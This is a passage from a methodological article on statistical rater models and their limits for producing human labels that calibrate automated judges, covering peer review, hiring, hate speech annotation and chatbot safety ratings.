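Calibration made almost no difference, as the model implies, because offsets account for only about 9% of the variance in scores. The difference between the columns is larger. Cortes and Lawrence consider the observed 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the prediction for two single reviewers, not for two averages of three reviewers.

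One plausible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on a committee discuss the papers and their scores move closer together. The model counts all agreement about a paper as quality, including agreement from the discussion. If this explains the whole gap, about a quarter of the variance that the model assigned to quality came from the committee's discussion.

### Scores and later citations

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the calibrated scores with citation counts on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

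The first figure is partly a result of selection, because accepted papers mostly have high scores and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Citations also depend on fashion and publicity. Reviewers were asked to judge potential impact separately, and that score correlated 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Their stated confidence correlated more strongly, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract readers.

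These results are about reviewers' judgement and do not show whether calibration improved the scores. Researchers could find out by also correlating the raw scores with citations and comparing the two correlations.

### When scales are not shifted copies

An additive model assumes that reviewers' scales differ only by a constant. Suppose a cautious reviewer gives a 5 to papers that deserve a 3 and a 6 to papers that deserve an 8. If colleagues score only the weak papers among these, the model will estimate an offset of +2 and subtract it from all of the reviewer's scores. A strong paper's 6 then becomes a 4, which is further from the 8 it deserves.

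Wang and Shah ask what can be recovered if each reviewer may distort the scale in any way that still gives better papers higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. If one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest, the lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, so choosing the higher-scoring paper is right half of the time. Wang and Shah prove that for any fixed rule, there is some pair of scales on which it does no better than guessing. Comparing mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing either, even with many reviewers per paper.

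A rule that uses chance does. It picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores, such as

probability = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

Suppose the papers deserve 0.8 and 0.2, one reviewer reports these values accurately, and the other adds 1 to everything.

| Who scores the better paper | Better paper's score | Worse paper's score | Gap | Chance of picking the better paper |
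|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 81% |
| Accurate reviewer | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 36% |

The average is 58%. The rule works because the gap is wider when the lenient reviewer has the better paper, whatever the shape of the two scales. But the rule depends on random assignment, which peer review does not use.

The rule also gives up a lot of accuracy to get this guarantee. In Wang and Shah's simulations, it was wrong about 46% of the time with one biased reviewer, against 50% for guessing. When both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, it was still wrong about 38% of the time, although picking the higher score would have made no mistakes. No conference would want to make decisions this way, but the result shows how much of an additive model's precision comes from its assumption about the scales.

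Comparisons within one reviewer's batch don't need that assumption. If a reviewer's scale preserves order, the reviewer thought the higher-scoring paper was better, however odd the scale. A developer who knows which scores came from the same reviewer can therefore count how often the automated judge orders pairs of papers as that reviewer did. A reviewer who scores four papers provides up to six pairs. This test can't show whether the judge is too harsh, and reviewers' random errors and shared preferences still affect the result.

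### Interviews and assessment centres

As with essay raters, interviewers' severity changes the ranking only when candidates have different interviewers. If each candidate sees only one interviewer, the interviewers have no candidates in common, so there is no overlap with which to correct for severity. A Rasch model is better suited to medical school selection interviews, in which applicants rotate through short stations with a different interviewer at each. Schools that run several circuits in parallel still need some interviewers to work in more than one, so that the circuits overlap.

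Assessment centres provide richer data because candidates complete several exercises, such as a simulated meeting, and assessors rate them on dimensions such as leadership. *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects* (Putka and Hoffman, 2013) divides the variance in such ratings into reliable and unreliable parts, much as a G-study does. *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (2022) cites reliabilities from this line of research that range from .74 to .97, with a median of .90. If these figures count all differences between assessors as error, rater effects make up at most 10% of the variance at the median reliability and 26% at the lowest.

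Rater effects can be much larger when people rate alone. They accounted for more than 49% of the variance in two samples of supervisors' ratings of their staff. Correcting for severity would remove only part of this, because the figure also includes each supervisor's view of particular employees.

Ratings can be highly reliable without measuring what they are meant to measure. The 2022 paper notes that dimensions contribute little to assessment-centre ratings, which mostly reflect general performance and performance on particular exercises. A "leadership" score could therefore be almost free of rater effects and still measure leadership poorly, as would an automated judge that reproduced it.

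### Language models tested as reviewers

ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers often use them to test language models as reviewers. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here reports correcting the human scores for reviewer severity first. They compare the models with raw human scores or plain averages. One obstacle is that the public records do not show which reviews came from the same person. Cortes and Lawrence could fit their model because they ran the conference they studied, and they kept the full data private to protect reviewers and authors.

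*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) comes closest. It calculates a theoretical ceiling like Uto's, which doesn't require knowing who the reviewers were. At ICLR 2025, a single review had a reliability of 0.327 and the average of about four reviews had a reliability of 0.663, so a judge's correlation with that average could be at most about 0.81.

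The ceiling rose to 0.951 on the study's own test set, which had far more very good and very bad papers than the conference did. Correlations from such samples are not comparable with those from ordinary samples. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 for three models, but its 100 papers were either rejected with scores of 1 to 4 or accepted with scores of 6 to 9. This left out borderline papers, which are the hardest to rank.

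An automated judge can also agree with the human average while understanding very little of what it scores. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), a language-model reviewer from the company Sakana had a correlation of 0.161 with human scores. The correlation was 0.330 for a simple model trained to predict scores from a paper's title and abstract, and 0.412 for a human reviewer.

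Measures of distance are even easier to do well on. *Style over Substance?* (2026) held out one reviewer per paper and measured how close that person and each judge came to the average of the other reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the humans 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match. But a judge that gave every paper the same middling score could also beat a human on this measure. With the NeurIPS variances, such a judge would typically be 1.34 points from the average of three reviewers, and a fourth reviewer would be 1.42 points away. Sonnet's scores did contain some information, since they predicted acceptance better than chance. The paper warns that agreement does not rule out systematic bias.

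In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) calibrated the judge but did not correct the human scores. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 ICLR papers under different instructions. Telling it to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided reduced its average leniency from 1.46 points to 0.20, but barely changed its rank correlation with the average human scores, from 0.377 to 0.387. Instructions based on past scores brought its average within 0.05 points of the human average but lowered the correlation to 0.321. Prompts can therefore match a judge's severity to the reviewers' without making it better at telling papers apart. Differences between research areas also remained after Qin and colleagues put the judge's scores on the human scale.

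Correcting for reviewers' severity would probably not change these correlations much. If ICLR reviewers resemble those at NeurIPS in 2014, perfectly removing their severity offsets would raise a judge's correlation with the average of three reviews by about 2%, for example from 0.50 to 0.51. The correction could matter more if severity differs between research areas, but then the few links between areas would make it unreliable.

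### Language models tested as applicant screeners

Hiring studies have even weaker targets, and those described here do not report correcting recruiters' scores either. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) reports average candidate scores of 7.76 from a language model and 7.68 from human-resources staff, and takes this as a sign of high agreement. Two sets of scores can have the same average even if they rank the candidates in opposite orders.

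*Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) found that recruiters who agreed more with the judge also agreed more with the majority of recruiters, and considers this strong support for the judge. The pattern shows the judge is close to the majority view, but that view may include a preference most recruiters share. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) replaced the recruiters with three language models, which gave different verdicts on 39% of the résumés. A rater model could estimate how severe each of the three is, but not how any of them compares with a recruiter.

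In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that few studies have measured whether screening models make valid decisions, partly because researchers lack large sets of résumés with a known correct ranking. They propose a way to audit these models without relying on such sets or on recruiters' scores.

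## Bias shared by the whole panel survives correction

Rater models compare raters with one another, so they cannot detect a bias that all raters share. A short proof shows this for severity, and the same argument applies to a shared prejudice against one group of writers.

### Why ratings cannot locate the zero point

An additive model predicts the rating of item n by rater j from

qualityₙ − severityⱼ + other terms

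This sum is the expected score in the peer-review models and the log-odds of a higher score in a Rasch model. Now add any number c to the quality of every item and to the severity of every rater:

(qualityₙ + c) − (severityⱼ + c) = qualityₙ − severityⱼ

Adding the same constant c to every item's quality and every rater's severity leaves every predicted rating unchanged, because c cancels when severity is subtracted from quality. The original and shifted values therefore have the same likelihood and fit statistics on any data. More raters, more items or better links don't help, because c cancels in the new pairs too. If a panel takes one point off everything, it gives the same ratings that a fair panel would give to work one point worse.

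Setting the average severity to zero is therefore only a convention. A Bayesian model with a severity prior centred on zero relies on the same convention.

A wrong c moves every label by the same amount. This can affect which items reach a pass mark, but it doesn't change their ranking. A bias against one group is more harmful because it does change the ranking.

### A penalty against one group

Suppose that every rater takes p points off work from group B. The prediction for that work is then

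qualityₙ − p − severityⱼ

A model without a penalty term makes the same predictions if it sets the quality of each group B item to (qualityₙ − p). The estimated quality then includes the penalty, so a severity correction cannot detect it.

An analyst who suspects a penalty could add a term for each rater's treatment of group B. But adding the same constant to all of these penalties and to the quality of every item in group B again leaves the predictions unchanged. To get estimates, the analyst needs a second convention, usually that the penalties average zero across the raters. That convention assumes that the panel as a whole treats group B fairly, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

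The group could be a set of people, all long answers, or a single essay, and the analyst need not know that it exists. This is why the padded essay in the earlier example kept its two undeserved points.

### Three biased raters and one fair one

Suppose four raters all score the same work from two equally large groups, and the work in each group deserves an average of 6. Raters 1, 2 and 3 take one point off everything from group B, but Rater 4 does not. The raters are otherwise identical.

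| | Average for A | Average for B | Gap | Reported treatment of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 6 | 5 | −1 | 0.25 too harsh |
| Rater 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.75 too lenient |
| Whole panel | 6 | 5.25 | −0.75 | |

Because every rater scored every item, the model estimates each item's quality as the plain average of its scores, which puts group B 0.75 points too low. The model treats this gap as a real difference between the groups. Rater 4, who shows no gap, therefore appears 0.75 points too lenient toward group B, while the three biased raters appear only 0.25 points too harsh.

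The Rasch program Facets can report such differences in two ways. Winsteps' *Table 14 is the pairwise bias report* describes a direct comparison of how one rater treats two groups, which corresponds to the 0.75 and 0.25 here. The figures in Winsteps' *Table 13 Bias report* are relative to the rater's overall severity. With two equally large groups, these figures would be half as big, so Rater 4 would appear 0.375 points too lenient toward B and 0.375 points too harsh toward A.

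Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior* suggests that a difference may need to reach half a score point before it matters in practice. If the analyst applies this threshold to the direct comparison, it flags only Rater 4, who is the fair one. Dropping Rater 4 would lower group B's average to 5, a point below what the work deserves. Adjusting each rater's scores for the reported bias would bring all four raters' averages for group B to 5.25 and leave the labels unchanged.

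More generally, if a share f of the raters applies a penalty p, group B's quality comes out f × p too low. A fair rater appears f × p too lenient toward the group, and a biased rater appears (1 − f) × p too harsh. For a panel of four and a penalty of one point:

| Number of biased raters | Error in B's quality | Fair rater appears | Biased rater appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 too lenient | 0.75 too harsh |
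| 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 too lenient | 0.50 too harsh |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.75 too lenient | 0.25 too harsh |
| 4 | −1.00 | – | unbiased |

When all four raters are biased, the labels are at their worst and the analysis finds nothing wrong.

Test developers have the same problem with exam questions. Andrich and Hagquist (2012) explain in *Real and Artificial Differential Item Functioning* that when some questions really favour one group, a standard detection method makes the other questions appear to favour the other group. One maxim is to treat the largest bias as the real one, which would identify Rater 4 as biased in the example with four raters. According to a later note to Luppescu's *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined*, the maxim assumes a unique reference point, but a different reference point can make a different question look the most biased.

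Replacing the mean with the median does not help either. The four raters' averages for group B are 5, 5, 5 and 6, so the median is 5, which is further from the deserved 6 than the mean.

An outlying rater "may actually be the best rater", as Margaret Wu points out in the journal issue that *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) introduces. Wu mainly meant raters who separate strong from weak work more sharply than their colleagues do, but the warning applies equally to a rater who does not share the panel's bias.

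### A correct minority in a Dawid–Skene model

Dawid–Skene models have the same weakness. Suppose the four raters now mark 100 pieces of work as pass or fail. Rater 4 is always right, and the other three are right about everything except the good work from group B, which they always fail.

| Work | Number of items | Raters 1, 2 and 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, group A | 25 | pass | pass |
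| Poor, group A | 25 | fail | fail |
| Good, group B | 25 | fail | pass |
| Poor, group B | 25 | fail | fail |

The best-fitting model puts the 25 items that everyone passed in the good class and the other 75 in the poor class. By this classification, Raters 1, 2 and 3 make no mistakes, while Rater 4 passes a third of the poor work. The model therefore estimates their accuracy at 100% and Rater 4's at 75%, when their true accuracy is 75% and Rater 4's is 100%.

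This solution reproduces the votes exactly and satisfies conditional independence, so no test of fit would reject it. It labels all of group B's work poor, although half of it is good.

Within group B, three raters fail everything and Rater 4 passes half. Even if each rater had a separate confusion matrix for each group, two explanations would fit these ratings equally well. Either half of the work is good and only Rater 4 notices, or all of it is poor and Rater 4 passes half of it at random.

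### Looking for raters who treat groups differently

*Differential rater functioning* means that a rater is more severe or lenient toward one group or kind of work than toward others. Language testers have long looked for it. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, for example, Eckes tested whether raters' severity depended on the examinee's gender.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, describe three methods:

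- The analyst fits the Rasch model separately to the work of each group, keeping the difficulty of the criteria fixed, and compares each rater's severity in the different fits.
- The analyst fits one model to all the work, with an extra term for each combination of rater and group.
- The analyst sorts the raters into groups as well and estimates a term for each combination of rater group and work group. This is useful when individual raters have scored too little for reliable estimates of their own.

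Facets estimates the terms in a single model in two steps, according to Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*. It first estimates quality, difficulty, severity and the thresholds as usual and fixes them. It then sums the differences between a rater's observed and expected scores for one group and divides by the statistical information in those ratings, which gives a first estimate of the rater's bias in logits. The quality estimates therefore already include any penalty that the panel shares before Facets estimates bias.

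These methods can show that two raters treat a group differently, and by how much, but not which rater is right when the only reference is the rest of the panel. Eckes calls this an internal frame of reference.

### A hate speech scale built from human ratings

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus shows how this limit affects real data. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) recruited 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker labeled 26 comments, answering ten questions about each on matters ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. Six of the comments came from a shared reference set, and each of the other 20 went to four workers. This overlap linked all the workers on one scale.

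A many-facet Rasch model turned the answers into a hatefulness score for each comment and a severity score for each worker. A higher hatefulness score means a more hateful comment, so a severe worker is one who is less likely to call a comment hateful.

The scores had a reliability of 94%, but Kennedy and colleagues point out that they could still be biased, because raters can agree on a biased assessment. The annotators were also far from representative of the people the comments were about. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 80% of them were white and 85% were straight.

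The project also removed annotators who seemed careless. Some of its checks, such as a minimum completion time, did not depend on the rest of the panel's answers. But another check removed annotators with extreme severity, and ratings alone cannot show whether such annotators are careless or unusually perceptive.

In their study of annotator identity, Sachdeva and colleagues found that people generally judged comments about their own racial group more severely. They compared how 4,276 annotators rated comments about Black people and comments about white people, accounting for each comment's estimated hatefulness. For the median Black annotator, the odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the comment was about Black people than about white people. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. Annotators varied widely within both groups, and most individual differences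 were too small to distinguish from chance.

If each fit sets the average severity to zero, the largest group of annotators will come out close to neutral whatever its habits are, like the three biased raters in the earlier example. In that case, these ratios don't show that only the white annotators are neutral. The difference between the two groups, about 0.38 logits or a ratio of 1.46, is more informative because it does not depend on where the zero lies. In a pool with nine white annotators for every Black annotator, the average would be 0.04 logits from the typical white annotator and 0.34 from the typical Black annotator, so the corrected scores would closely follow the white annotators' standard.

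Sachdeva and colleagues call these differences "sensitivities" rather than "bias" because hate speech has no agreed true label. They still recommend interventions to bring the majority group's sensitivity closer to the minority's, because the majority lacks the minority's lived experience. This reason for preferring the minority's standard does not come from the ratings.

On the Hugging Face page for the public *Measuring Hate Speech* dataset, scores above 0.5 count as approximately hate speech. If the panel placed all comments about one group 0.3 logits too low, comments that deserved scores between 0.5 and 0.8 would fall below this threshold and not be counted as hate speech.

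### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used this corpus to test whether language models treat comments about some groups differently. They had nine models label 5,990 comments, each of which at least four people had rated and most of those people had matched to the same target group. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, and then fitted this model to the language models' answers:

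log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = human score − human question difficulty − model severity − thresholdₖ − term for this model and target group

A positive term means that the model is less likely to rate comments about that group as hateful than its overall severity would predict, and a negative term means the opposite. Nine models and 14 target groups gave 126 terms, and 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six significant terms at the 5% level, or 13 at the 10% level.

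All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were more likely to rate comments about Jews that way. They were generally less likely to do so for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely to do so, and the less capable ones more likely. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms.

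What these terms mean depends on whether the human scale is right. If the panel is itself too slow to see hate toward a group, each term measures a difference:

term = model's slowness toward the group − panel's slowness toward the group

If the panel placed comments about Muslims 0.3 logits too low, a model that rated every comment correctly would have a term of −0.3, and its odds of giving a more hateful rating would appear 1.35 times too high. A model that also placed those comments 0.3 logits too low would have a term of zero and look unbiased.

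The results for comments about Muslims therefore have at least two possible explanations. The panel's slowness is part of all nine terms, so a panel that overlooked some hostility toward Muslims would shift all nine in the observed direction. Similar training among the language models could do the same. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training makes language models quick to apply the overall hate speech label.

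However, a panel that overlooks hostility toward groups to which few of its members belong cannot explain all the results. Such a panel would probably also be too slow to see hostility in comments about gay people, which would make an accurate model look quick to see it. The models were generally slower than the human scale, so either they overlook even more hostility than the panel does or the panel is too quick to see it.

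Some comparisons between models remain valid even if the human scale is skewed, because subtracting one model's term for a group from another's cancels the panel's shared bias. Sachdeva and Boudol's results therefore show that more and less capable models rate comments about Black people differently, relative to their own overall severity, but we cannot tell which are closer to the truth.

The panel's bias also cancels out when a model is compared with itself. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions and re-estimated each model's severity on the same comments. Four models became significantly more severe, and the odds of a more hateful rating fell by a factor of up to 1.84. Because the comments were the same, this shift is a fault in the models, not in the human scale. Developers can test a judge for sensitivity to question order without knowing whether the human ratings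 are right, but they need a trustworthy reference to test it for bias against a group.

### How a biased judge gets the better score

An automated judge can learn a panel's bias from its labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) studied how social stereotypes affect annotators' individual labels, pooled labels and hate speech classifiers. An earlier version of the study, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), states its conclusion in its title. That version fitted a separate Rasch model to the comments about each of eight social groups, to measure how readily each annotator labelled comments as hateful relative to the other annotators. A stereotype that affected all the annotators equally would not have changed these measures.

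Testing such a judge against corrected labels can reward it for the bias. Suppose a panel takes one point off work from group B, which makes up half of the items. The deserved scores have a variance of 1 and the same average in both groups. One judge is fair, and another has learned the one-point penalty. Both also make random errors with a variance of 0.2. Differences in rater severity and random error add a variance of 1 to the raw labels, and a perfect correction with unlimited ratings would remove all of it.

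| Target | Correlation of the fair judge | Correlation of the biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved scores | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Raw labels | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Perfectly corrected labels | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The biased judge correlates better than the other judge with both the noisy and the cleaned human labels, although its scores are further from the deserved ones. Cleaning the labels raises both correlations by the same factor, which widens the gap between them from 0.08 to 0.11. A developer who might have dismissed the smaller gap as chance can then be confident in choosing the wrong judge.

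A correction that also overrules a correct minority can lower the fair judge's score. In the example with pass and fail labels, a judge that is always right agrees with Raters 1, 2 and 3 on 75% of items and with Rater 4 on all of them, an average of 81%. It agrees with the Dawid–Skene labels on only 75% of items. A judge that copies the three biased raters averages 94% agreement with the four raters, but agrees with the Dawid–Skene labels on 100% of items.

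A group fairness check can mislead in the same way. The fair judge scores group B's work one point higher than the corrected labels do, so it appears to favour group B. Calibrating the judge separately for each group removes this apparent favouritism by applying the panel's penalty to group B's scores.

Real comparisons rarely show how much of a judge's advantage comes from shared bias. Kennedy and colleagues trained a language model called RoBERTa on their corpus, and its predictions correlated .84 with the corrected scores. Existing toxicity scores from Jigsaw, a Google unit, correlated .66. RoBERTa may have been better at recognising hate speech, and it was trained to measure the right quantity, whereas toxicity is a somewhat different concept. But it also learned from the same pool of annotators whose ratings defined the target, so some of its lead may come from reproducing their shared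 biases.

### When correction does reduce bias

Correction can reduce bias against a group when only a few raters are biased. If one rater in four takes a point off group B, the group's plain average is 0.25 points too low. A severity correction alone would not help when everyone scores everything, but an analysis of differential rater functioning would show that the biased rater is 0.75 points too harsh toward the group. Removing that rater would eliminate the error. The median of the four scores would also be right, and in the pass-or-fail example, a Dawid–Skene model would classify all 100 items correctly.

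Correcting the ratings this way relies on knowing that the majority of raters are fair. The raters' averages for group B would be 5, 6, 6 and 6 if one rater scored its work a point too low, but also if the work deserved a 5 and three raters scored it a point too high. In the second case, removing the outlier would remove the only accurate rater.

Researchers can test a statistical adjustment for rater effects by adding bias to the ratings. İlhan (2019) altered a dataset so that raters became biased toward particular examinees, applied an adjustment and compared the result with the original data. This comparison could not reveal a bias that all the raters already shared, because the original data would contain it too.

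Correction is more dependable when the problem is uneven assignment of raters. Suppose one rater takes a point off all work and another takes nothing off. If the harsh rater scores 80% of group B's work and 20% of group A's, the raw averages are 0.8 points too low for B and 0.2 too low for A. Group B appears 0.6 points worse, although neither rater treats it differently. If both raters score enough of the same work, the model can estimate the one-point difference in severity and remove the entire 0.6-point gap.

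The Measuring Hate Speech project prevented most of this problem by assigning comments at random and giving every annotator some from across the expected range of hatefulness. Hiring and peer review are more likely to need the correction, because strict interviewers or reviewers may see mostly one kind of candidate or paper.

The work that both raters score should come from both groups. Suppose Rater X takes a point off group B only, and Rater Y is fair. If they share only work from group A, they appear equally severe, and the model leaves X's scores for group B too low. If they share only work from group B, X appears one point harsher overall, and the model raises X's scores for both groups relative to Y's, although X scored group A correctly. If they share work from both groups, the analyst can see that they differ only on group B, but needs other evidence to know that Y is the fair one.

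## Disagreement that is not error

Raters can all make the same mistake, such as taking a point off one group's work, but they can also disagree without any of them being mistaken. For example, when two people rate a chatbot's answer for helpfulness, one may look for completeness and the other for brevity. Standard rater models cannot represent this kind of disagreement because they assume that each item has a single true value and that everything else in a rating comes from the rater or from chance.

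| Model | True value of an item | Where disagreement goes |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch | One quality | Severity, thresholds and misfit |
| Dawid–Skene | One class | The raters' error rates |
| Generalizability theory | One average-rater score | Rater variance and residual |

### Two camps of raters

Suppose four raters mark 100 chatbot answers as helpful (pass) or unhelpful (fail). Raters 1 and 2 pass every complete answer, and Raters 3 and 4 pass every short one. Each rater always follows their own standard.

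| Answers | Number | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and short | 25 | pass | pass |
| Complete and long | 25 | pass | fail |
| Incomplete and short | 25 | fail | pass |
| Incomplete and long | 25 | fail | fail |

A Rasch model gives the 50 answers in the middle rows the same quality and a 50% chance of a pass from every rater, but each camp considers half of these answers clearly helpful and the other half clearly unhelpful.

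The usual diagnostics do not show that the disagreement is systematic. All four raters pass 50 answers, so they appear equally severe. On the divided answers, the expected score is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so every rating gives a squared standardised residual of 0.5² / 0.25 = 1. Infit and outfit are therefore 1 for every rater, which is the ideal value. The other 50 answers have no finite estimates and do not affect this result. A G-study would attribute a third of the variance to the answers and two-thirds to the residual, although the ratings contain no random error.

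The best-fitting Dawid–Skene model uses one camp's labels as the true classes, rather than a compromise between the two, and gives the other camp an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Either camp's labels fit equally well, so the starting values determine which the model uses. If a fifth rater joins either camp, the model uses that camp's labels.

### A split panel in a summarization benchmark

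SummEval, the benchmark that Cong and colleagues analysed, contains a real split of this kind. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had language models score its 1,600 summaries and compared their scores separately with those of the three experts and the five crowd workers. The table shows the correlations for the largest judge, a 32-billion-parameter model.

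| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .568 | .030 | .040 | .627 |
| Consistency | .605 | .025 | .006 | .628 |
| Fluency | .433 | .028 | .052 | .618 |
| Relevance | .594 | .073 | .072 | .613 |

The crowd workers agreed with each other but hardly at all with the experts. Correcting for random error barely changes the judge's correlation with the crowd, because the average of five crowd workers already had a reliability of about .83. On coherence, the correction raises that correlation only from .030 to .033. As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from .133 to .550, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded .053.

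Narayanan ruled out summary length and halo as explanations but could not identify the cause. The procedures also differed, since the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than would be expected by chance. The crowd ratings are therefore useless for ranking these systems, though they may measure something else.

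Pooling all eight people's ratings would hide the disagreement between the crowd workers and the experts. If the two panels' averages are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the average of all eight ratings correlates .86 with the crowd's average and .51 with the experts' average, because there are more crowd workers than experts.

### The case for keeping disagreement, and the reply

*EVADE* (2025), a study of error detection, describes *human label variation* as annotators giving different but plausible labels to the same item. *Perspectivism* is the view that datasets and evaluations should preserve these differences instead of reducing them to one label.

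*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political posts by different but consistent standards. On this view, a post that 90% of people find dehumanizing is more dehumanizing than one that 60% find dehumanizing, but a majority vote gives both posts the same label.

Small panels can also make divided opinion look settled. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 safety ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". If opinion is evenly divided, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

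The reply is that many tasks have one intended standard. A scan either shows a tumour or does not, even if radiologists disagree. Resnick and colleagues note that many content platforms take the same view of their rules, and treat disagreement about a post as a sign only that the post is hard to judge. Similarly, if an exam's scoring guide asks for completeness, a grader who rewards brevity gives the wrong score, even if they do so consistently.

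This reply works only if the standard covers the case. Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, imagines an instruction to label comments toxic or safe, with no mention of sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. If the two readings differ on 20% of comments and nothing in the labels shows which one the developer intended, any set of labels is wrong on at least 10% of comments under one of the readings, however many raters the developer hires. Anahtarci proves a general version of this limit for labels supplied by a language model. Here the developer needs to decide whether sarcasm counts before correcting anyone's ratings.

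### Telling a different standard from a mistake

Repeat ratings show whether a disagreement is stable. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, their disagreement is mostly noise. In the helpfulness example, raters would repeat their own labels every time but match the other group only half the time.

Aroyo and colleagues repeated their experiment after four months, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers on conversations they had already rated, and one changed 3,199. Raters averaged about 10,000 answers per round, so ten changes could be a tiny share, but 3,199 is so many that counting that rater's labels as a perspective would be hard to justify. Stability doesn't prove that a rater is right, though, because someone who misreads a scoring guide may misread it the same way four months later.

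*Dimensionality checks* look for patterns in the residuals, the part of the ratings that the model leaves unexplained. In the helpfulness example, Raters 1 and 2 have identical residuals on the divided answers, and Raters 3 and 4 have the exact opposite. A principal component analysis of the residuals would find one component that separates the camps perfectly, even though the fit statistics are ideal. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a related measure, the agreement between two raters' evaluations after adjusting for their biases. With two camps, agreement should be high within each camp and low between them, but raters who learned the same mistake would also form a camp.

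If raters' disagreement might follow known groups, such as experts and crowd workers, an analyst can fit the model separately to each group's ratings and correlate the resulting quality estimates. After allowing for random error, a correlation near 1 means that both groups judge quality on the same scale, although one may be more severe than the other.

Aroyo and colleagues used a simpler comparison, the average distance between two raters' answers to 24 safety questions about a conversation. On average, two American raters differed on about one question and two Indian raters on about 2.3. A large distance within a group shows only that its members disagree with each other. If a group's members agree with each other but not with outsiders, that suggests they apply a different standard. Women in the study showed this pattern, with ratings that were very similar to each other's and significantly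 different from men's.

*Raters' reasons* come closest to separating error from legitimate variation. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how one sentence relates to another, explained their labels, and later judged whether each explanation supported its label. A label was probably an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, while an item probably allows more than one reading if several different labels survive this check. The method misses mistakes that annotators do not recognise. Where a scoring guide exists, someone else can compare the reasons with it and find, for example, a low score given because an answer was "too long" when the guide never mentions length.

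### A Rasch analysis of chatbot safety ratings

Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, applied many-facet Rasch measurement to DICES, the safety dataset that Pandita and colleagues used in their simulations. DICES is a good test case because its creators deliberately recruited a diverse pool of raters.

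Niu and colleagues randomly selected five of the 123 raters and 100 of the 350 conversations. They analysed six ratings of each conversation: harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, policy guidelines and overall safety. Raters could answer no, unsure or yes. A high score means harm, so the most "severe" rater is the one who reported the least harm.

The raters' severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. The odds of choosing the next higher answer were therefore 12 times as high for the most lenient rater as for the most severe, given the same conversation and question. Pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time, but infit was between 0.89 and 1.16 for all five. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters were each consistent but understood safety differently, which may be legitimate in this setting.

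The fit statistics cannot support that conclusion on their own. The helpfulness example shows they can be perfect when the model is wrong, and a rater who answered "no" to almost everything without reading might also look severe and predictable. The most severe rater gave scores near zero throughout. According to *GRASP* (2023), which compares demographic groups in the same data, the dataset's creators considered 19 of the 123 raters unreliable. Five raters drawn at random from the full pool have a 57% chance of including at least one of them. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) says more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error.

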